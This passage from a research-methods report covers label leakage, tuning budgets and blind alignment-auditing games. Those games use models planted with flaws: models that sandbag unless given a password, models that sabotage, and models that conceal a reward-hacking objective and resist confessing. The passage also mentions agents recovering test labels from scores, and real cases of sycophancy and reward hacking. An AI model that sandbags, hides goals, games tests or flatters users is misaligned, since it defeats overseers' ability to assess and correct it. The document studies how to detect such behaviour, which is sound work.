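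Prompts chosen by either rule scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt and closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. In the selection formula from the start of the report, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.4. Some of the best prompt's lead is probably luck, because Perez and colleagues seem to have selected and scored it on the same test examples, 120 for each kind of fact. For most model sizes, a prompt chosen by cross-validation beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. Using 40 examples instead of five did not clearly improve the results.

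The effect on rankings was clearest for ADAPET, then the leading few-shot method on a set of eight language tasks called SuperGLUE. Its developers had used validation labels to choose when to stop training and how many words to hide from the model during training. Perez and colleagues tried 16 combinations of these settings, and the best averaged 77.2, close to the published score of 77.3. When they chose the settings by cross-validation on 32 labelled examples, the average fell to 73.0, slightly below the 73.9 expected from a random choice. This moved ADAPET from first place to below two older methods, iPET and PET, which had published scores of 76.8 and 74.1. Perez and colleagues did not retest the older methods, whose scores may also be too high. Their developers reported using no validation set, but Perez and colleagues doubt that anyone could design such elaborate methods without one.

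They recommend that researchers report every prompt they considered and count validation examples as labelled data. Researchers should then compare a method that learns from 32 examples, but was tuned on 500 others, with methods that train on all 532. They also advise against borrowing settings that earlier researchers tuned on the same benchmark.

There is less evidence on whether practice changed in this field. At least one influential alignment study, the 2022 paper on contrast-consistent search, still used a prompt chosen with labels in one of its tests. Perez and colleagues' exact figures are a poor guide to current models, which are far more capable than GPT-3.

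### When the ranking depends on the number of trials

IQL and CQL, from the preference experiments described earlier, are algorithms for offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from recorded behaviour and is meant for settings where trying out actions would be slow, expensive or dangerous. But researchers often train many policies with different settings, run them all in a simulator and report the best. A user with a real robot may be able to try only a few.

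Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, proposed reporting how good the best policy found would be for each number of policies tried. Suppose researchers train five policies with each of two methods. Method A's policies score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and method B's score 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80. Reporting only each method's best policy would put A ahead by 90 to 80. But someone who can try only one policy should choose B, whose policies average 70, compared with 50 for A's.

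The budget curve covers the cases in between. If V₁ to V_N are the scores of N policies from lowest to highest, the expected best score in k random trials is

Σ Vᵢ × [(i/N)ᵏ − ((i − 1)/N)ᵏ]

where the sum runs over all N policies and the bracket is the probability that policy i is the best of those tried. For two trials of method A, the five probabilities are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, so the expected best score is (10 + 90 + 250 + 490 + 810)/25 = 66.

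| Policies tried | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 3 | 74.0 | 76.0 |
| 4 | 78.7 | 77.2 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 77.9 |
| 10 | 87.7 | 79.4 |

*Expected best score with invented data. The formula lets the same policy come up twice, so five trials do not guarantee the top score.*

Method B is better for up to three trials, and method A is better for four or more. The curve requires no extra experiments because researchers already have all the scores from tuning.

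Kurenkov and Kolesnikov found such changes in ranking in published data. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, copying the recorded actions gave the best result for up to three trials, but CQL was best by a wide margin in the final comparison.

| Method | Settings tried in total | 1 trial | 2 trials | 3 trials | 8 trials | Best of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 3 | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | 2,179 |
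| CQL | 30 | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,832 |
| PLAS | 15 | 1,475 | 1,833 | 1,996 | 2,316 | 2,507 |

*Expected return on Hopper.*

The last column compares the best of 30 attempts with the best of three, so it partly measures how hard the researchers searched. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov therefore ran their own tests on energy, finance and industrial control tasks, searching equally for every method. Copying again held up well when few trials were allowed. They admit that the curve does not account for the harm of trying a bad policy, which matters in medicine or driving.

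### Counting single episodes

Four years later, *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jackson, Berdica et al., 2025) still found that researchers often tuned in the test environment without documenting it. The paper defines a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each setting, so the many papers that allowed different ranges for different tasks were in effect proposing a different method each time.

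Kurenkov and Kolesnikov had assumed that a trial reveals a policy's true average score, but in practice one run gives one noisy score. To make the trials more realistic, Jackson and colleagues count individual runs, called episodes, and use a standard rule to choose which policy to run next, balancing those that have scored well against those hardly tried. They trained 20 policies for each method and dataset, then simulated this search 500 times with eight of them.

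More trials sometimes made the choice worse. Suppose one policy always scores 70, while several others average 60 but occasionally score 100. After one episode each, an erratic one may well look best, and this becomes more likely as the user tries more of them. Jackson and colleagues found such "distractor" policies on Hopper, where they caused a temporary dip in the budget curve.

None of the ten algorithms did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC was best on five of them for at least some number of episodes, and IQL on four. Three algorithms that learn a model of the environment did worse than copying on every dataset outside the walking and running tasks on which their developers had first tested them. They did worse even though Jackson and colleagues, like earlier researchers, gave them privileged information, the true rule for when an episode ends. Jackson and colleagues advise others to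 stop doing this.

They then combined parts of ReBRAC and IQL into a new algorithm, which beat ReBRAC at every number of episodes on six of the nine datasets. However, they chose which parts to combine after seeing results on the same nine datasets. Counting episodes doesn't correct for that selection, so measuring how much of the lead is real would require new datasets.

### Offline research since then

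Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, usually trying about 200 combinations of settings per algorithm and dataset. Tuning changed the ranking of the algorithms. For example, IQL overtook BCQ. On tasks with continuous movements, 25 to 50 trials were enough to find most of the improvement in the best score, but the ranking took more trials to settle. A simple method that imitates only the better recordings came first on the Atari games.

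Omi and colleagues ran every policy in its environment for 100 episodes, so their tables show what each algorithm can achieve after an extensive search. They defend this by arguing that training large models now often costs more than testing them. A user with few trials needs the budget curves instead, and could compute them from the published individual scores.

Other researchers limit the tuning. *Entropy-Regularized Adjoint Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tunes on only two representative tasks from each group and uses a small grid of settings, though this still requires test runs. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a fixed number of trials between choosing a policy and improving it.

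Researchers can also choose settings from the recordings alone. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) predicts each policy's performance without running it. The predictions had a strong, statistically significant correlation with true performance on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. On the other ten, a user could not rely on the predictions and would have no way to know it. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) trains a controller that decides how long buses should wait at stops. It proposes choosing the settings by the value the critic predicts from historical data, and uses a simulator to check how well this works.

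The number of trials a test should allow depends on the application. A laboratory can safely run ten policies on a robot arm, so forbidding all trials would make the test harder than the real task. A bus company may be willing to try one or two controllers on a quiet route, and a hospital may not be able to try any untested treatment policy on its patients.

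## How an alignment study could work without the answers

The researchers in those fields could have looked up the answers they chose not to use, but in a blind study someone else keeps the answers. Alignment researchers do this in auditing games, where one team gives a language model a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, 2025), the model had an objective related to reward hacking and had learned to conceal it. Three of the four auditing teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

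### Telling flawed models from harmless ones

Later games include harmless models, so a team can also lose by being too suspicious. Taylor, Black and colleagues ran such a game at the UK's AI Security Institute (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that didn't. The sandbagging models scored at least 10 points higher on some test when the prompt contained a password, which proved that they had the ability and provided the game's ground truth.

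A blue team of the same size received the five models and their test results. It didn't know which models were sandbagging or how the red team had trained them, and it had to report any accidental leak. It also couldn't use comparisons between the five models as evidence, because a real auditor may have only one model to judge. A referee enforced the rules.

After a practice game, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes to the models' activations. It classified one of the five models correctly. It accused all three harmless models of sandbagging, and the only model it recommended for deployment was sandbagging. The team wasn't told these results before it got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on up to 16 worked examples. It then recognized that the model it had recommended was sandbagging and cleared one of the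 harmless models, but it also withdrew its one correct accusation, so it finished with two out of five correct.

Once everyone knew the answers, the two teams looked for methods the blue team could have used to win. More training runs would probably have caught the second sandbagging model and cleared another harmless one, but the blue team had run out of time. The probes would have led to somewhat better verdicts, but the team hadn't trusted them enough. Taylor and colleagues caution that success after the game is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won. A study without blinding would have had only results like these, obtained by people who already knew the answers.

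Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran an easier game with a better outcome in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it, and added two harmless models. The auditing tool Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit, and one researcher had two hours to judge all five models. He got all five right, which random guessing would do one time in 32. Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher found the evidence against the other two by reading the individual transcripts with the highest scores.

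### Games that can be repeated

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI agent can start each attempt without that knowledge. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent replayed Anthropic's game and found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when a second program pooled the findings of many parallel attempts.

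The developers knew the answers, even though the agents didn't, and they had only this one game, so they used it both to improve the agent and to test it. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, explains that this matters more in auditing than in most agent tests because thinking of the right hypothesis is most of the work, and checking it is easy. A developer who knows that a model sabotages its successor's training might unintentionally write instructions that steer the agent toward that possibility.

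AuditBench reduces this problem by using many flaws. Its 56 models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools, running an agent 16 times on each model with each set. They used only six of the behaviours to develop the tools. Their reported averages appear to cover all 14, so an average over the other eight would be a cleaner test.

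The agent ended each run with ten guesses, and the hidden behaviour was among them in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. A grader that knew the answer counted a run as a success if any guess was right. A real auditor would have no such grader, and so would not know which of the ten guesses, if any, was right.

Some tools also looked better to people who knew the answer. During development, Sheshadri and colleagues judged tools by whether their output was informative about the true behaviour. One tool's output for a model that cheats on programming tests mentioned the format of competitive programming problems. Anyone who knows about the cheating would see a good clue there, but the agents only asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

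### What blinding leaves in place

The organisers of a blind auditing game still know the answer. They choose the flaw, the tools, the time limit and the definition of winning, and each choice can make the game easier or harder than a real audit. Taylor and colleagues made their game harder by letting the red team choose the tests on which the models were judged. Treutlein and colleagues' game was easier because their saboteurs misbehaved in some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic.

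A planted flaw may also differ from one that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on a narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internal representations, so their models may be easier to audit than models whose problems are more diffuse. Even within AuditBench, audit results vary greatly with how the flaw was planted. On models trained on written descriptions of their behaviour, with the weaker training against confessing, the best tool raised the success rate to 86.6%. On models trained on example conversations, with the stronger training against confessing, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than ordinary chat. Nobody knows which of these a naturally flawed model would more closely resemble.

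### Scores that reveal less

Researchers often need some feedback before a study ends, but scores reveal information about the labels even when the labels themselves are hidden. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this in *The Ladder* with a participant who knows nothing about a yes-or-no test. The participant submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the combined answers would score about 61% on the test but only 50% on new questions.

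The Ladder prevents participants from learning from small score differences, which are mostly luck. It reports a new score only if it beats the last reported score by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of 1 point, submissions that score 70.2, 70.6, 71.3 and 71.9 produce rounded reports of 70, 70, 71 and 71.

For k submissions and n test questions, the largest error in the best reported score can grow like

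ordinary leaderboard: √(k/n)

Ladder: (log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

With 4,000 questions, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by only 1.1. The Ladder's limit holds however cleverly the participant uses earlier reports. Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates its margin from the chance error in the difference between the new submission's score and the previous best. They replayed 1,785 submissions to a competition on the website Kaggle with this version, and the ranking hardly changed. That competition had little overfitting, so the test shows only that the Ladder does no harm when it isn't needed.

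A participant with several accounts can get around the limit. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A team of AI agents that share their findings should therefore use a single ladder.

The reusable holdout, from Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, answers a wider range of questions:

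1. The researcher asks for a quantity such as a model's accuracy. The program computes it on both the training set and the held-out set.
2. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, such as 1 point, the program returns the training value. The researcher learns only that the model hasn't overfitted. The program adds a little random noise to the threshold so that borderline cases reveal less.
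3. If the values differ by more, the program returns the held-out value with some noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With high probability, every answer is close to the true value, even if the researcher bases each question on earlier answers. The researcher can ask a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of overfitted questions grows more slowly than the square of that size. The use of noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single example can influence the answers.

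The Ladder is easier to use in a weak-to-strong study than the reusable holdout, which needs a training value close to the true value. Here the training value would be the student's agreement with weak labels, which can be far from its accuracy. If a student agrees with its supervisor 75% of the time but is right 80% of the time, nearly every question would use up some of the reusable holdout's budget.

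Like an ordinary held-out test set, both tools protect against chance results, but they don't remove the gain from the oracle, which was 3.1 points for the ten variants at the start of the report.

Luck may also be a smaller problem than the theory suggests. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites a 2019 study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions, which found little evidence of substantial overfitting to public leaderboards. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that models for ImageNet, a heavily reused image benchmark, kept nearly the same ranking on new images. One reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that people who only check whether a submission is well above their previous best are in effect already using the Ladder. This doesn't apply to automated researchers that recover test labels from scores, as Wen and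 colleagues' agents did. And *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that earlier studies hadn't isolated the effect of tuning directly on a popular benchmark's test set, although the practice is common.

### Six rules for a study

The following protocol is a proposal that combines the practices described so far, not an established method.

| Rule | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
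| List every use of the correct answers, including in data preparation and inherited settings | Help that nobody noticed, such as balancing a dataset with its labels |
| Choose between versions only by signals that a user would have | Scores that a user could not reproduce |
| Fix the method and the measure of success before anyone opens the answers | Changing either one to suit the results |
| Limit and count the score queries | Lucky scores, and labels recovered from scores |
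| Test on new tasks and new models | Methods that depend on quirks of the data or model used in development |
| Report results with and without privileged selection | Uncertainty about how much the selection added |

The second rule allows any labels that a user could obtain. Researchers may also tune as much as they like on separate development tasks with known answers, because a user could do the same. The rule restricts only the tasks that stand in for questions nobody can answer.

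Researchers can apply the rules separately. Chen and colleagues, for example, had their automated researchers describe each method before training and did not use a final audit for selection. Budget curves from offline reinforcement learning extend the last rule to intermediate amounts of testing.

### The rules applied to an invented study

Suppose a team has a new loss for training a strong model on a weak model's labels and wants to know whether it beats plain training. The team picks three development tasks whose answers it can see. A colleague outside the team, the keyholder, picks three other tasks and keeps their answers from the team.

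The team first lists the steps that would normally use correct answers. The keyholder trains the weak supervisor, which requires those answers, and gives the team only the weak labels. The keyholder also trains the ceiling model. Balancing the number of yes and no answers would require the correct answers too, so the team leaves the sealed data unbalanced and estimates the share of yes answers from the weak labels. The team's code has default settings tuned on a set of science questions, so the keyholder makes sure that this set isn't among the sealed tasks.

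On the development tasks, the team tries many ideas and scores them freely. It also checks how well a student's agreement with held-out weak labels predicts the student's true accuracy, and finds a correlation of 0.3. This correlation is low, but agreement is the best signal available, so the team adopts it as the selection rule.

For each sealed task, the team trains ten versions with the new loss and ten with plain training, and uses the rule to pick one of each. It does this with two model families, one of which it never used in development. It then freezes the code, names accuracy on the sealed tasks as the measure of success, and sends the keyholder the predictions of all twenty versions with the two chosen ones marked. The keyholder opens the answers once and scores every version, so the keyholder can also see which ones an oracle would have chosen.

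Here are the results for one sealed task, where the supervisor scores 65% and the ceiling is 85%.

| | New loss | Plain training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten versions | 73.0 | 74.5 |
| Version chosen by agreement with weak labels | 74.4 (PGR 47%) | 75.0 (PGR 50%) |
| Version chosen by correct labels | 77.6 (PGR 63%) | 76.0 (PGR 55%) |

*Invented accuracies in per cent. They follow the selection formula, with a standard deviation across versions of 3 points for the new loss and 1 point for plain training.*

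If the team had used the correct labels to choose versions, it would have reported that the new loss beat plain training by 8 points of PGR. But a user without those labels should expect the new loss to do no better than plain training, and perhaps slightly worse. The team can't claim that plain training is better either, because each accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point on 2,000 questions.

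The bottom row is still worth publishing because it shows that good settings for the new loss exist, so a better way to find them without labels would make the method useful. The results for the second model family and the other two tasks show whether the pattern is specific to this model family and task.

The study can't show how the method would do on questions beyond human knowledge, because the keyholder had to know the answers to the sealed tasks.

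### The cost of following the rules

Once the team has seen the results on the three sealed tasks, it can use those tasks for development, but it needs new ones for its next claim. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, considers it generally too restrictive to make researchers specify a whole experiment in advance, because modern data analysis involves constant revision. He thinks attempts to limit what analysts do in practice are bound to fail, and prefers tools that make revision safe. This is a good argument against sealing every experiment, but a weaker one against sealing only the last, because the invented team could revise its method as often as it liked before then.

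Blind games take far more work than sealed datasets. Marks estimates that the model for Anthropic's game took 8 to 12 months of staff time, though he thinks he could now build a similar one in 1.5 to 3 months. Taylor and colleagues' blue team spent up to 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 hours each. A study would need about 96 models to measure an accuracy near 50% to within 10 percentage points either way. At the same pace, those models would take about 4,600 person-hours, more than two years of work for one person. Taylor and colleagues therefore give no detection rates.

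A blind test can also make a good method look bad, as when the blue team ran out of time for training runs that would probably have helped. Methods developed without the answers will often be worse at first. A team that selects with a correlation of 0.3 gets less than a third of the oracle's gain each time it chooses, and it may abandon a promising idea because it happened to pick poor settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow oracle results that are clearly labelled, and this exception is therefore most useful early in a line of research.

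Even such a study needs some ground truth. The hypothetical team learned that its selection signal had a correlation of 0.3 only by checking it against correct answers on the development tasks. It then had to assume that the correlation would be similar on other tasks.

### Should auditing have a score to improve?

Marks proposes that alignment auditing researchers aim to build tools that raise AI auditors' success rate on a standard set of test models. He compares this with research on network architectures, where everyone agrees on what counts as progress. He argues that without such a measure, new researchers don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which approaches are succeeding, and the field depends on the opinions of a few leading people. He adds that the necessary test models mostly don't exist yet.

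The researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments that great science develops new concepts, which nobody can score by the old ones' standards. He thinks a bad metric is worse than none, and wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment instead of optimising a measure that someone else designed. Marks agrees about bad metrics but thinks this one could be good. In his view, a researcher who claims an insight should be able to use it to solve a problem that others can't. Ngo replied that the bigger the advance, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve.

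Fabien Roger, another alignment researcher, doubts that small improvements in a success rate mean much. He expects most methods to work either almost always or almost never on a given model, and believes that most of the value lies in building good test models. AuditBench, published the following year, partly supports his expectation. For one model biased against AI regulation, the success rate rose from 1 run in 16 with ordinary chat to 15 in 16 with the best tools, but another tool had an intermediate rate of 8 in 16.

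Roger also thinks that researchers who know the answer can judge a tool fairly well if they try not to cheat, which would make blind agents less important. The clue about programming problems is evidence against this, because its value was obvious only to someone who knew what to look for.

Ryan Greenblatt, who broadly supports the proposal, worries most that the test models will differ from the dangerous ones. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so questioning them works well, but he doesn't expect that to hold for the systems that concern him most. In AuditBench, the three best tools all prompted the model in varied ways, and tools that examine its internals did worse. That ranking could reverse for a model better at concealment.

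A standard score would also bring back the problem it is meant to solve. If every team tunes its tools on the same test models, the planted flaws become research-only information that affects which tools are kept. Holding back some models and reporting scores through a ladder would make it harder for a tool to score well by luck, but teams could still end up keeping the tools that are best at finding planted flaws in particular.

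Marks shares this concern and suggests testing auditors on flaws that arose naturally, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a model, or Claude Sonnet 3.7's reward hacking. The problems that users discovered after release would serve as the answers. Such a test would miss any flaw that users never noticed, and auditing agents trained since then may have learned about the known flaws in training.
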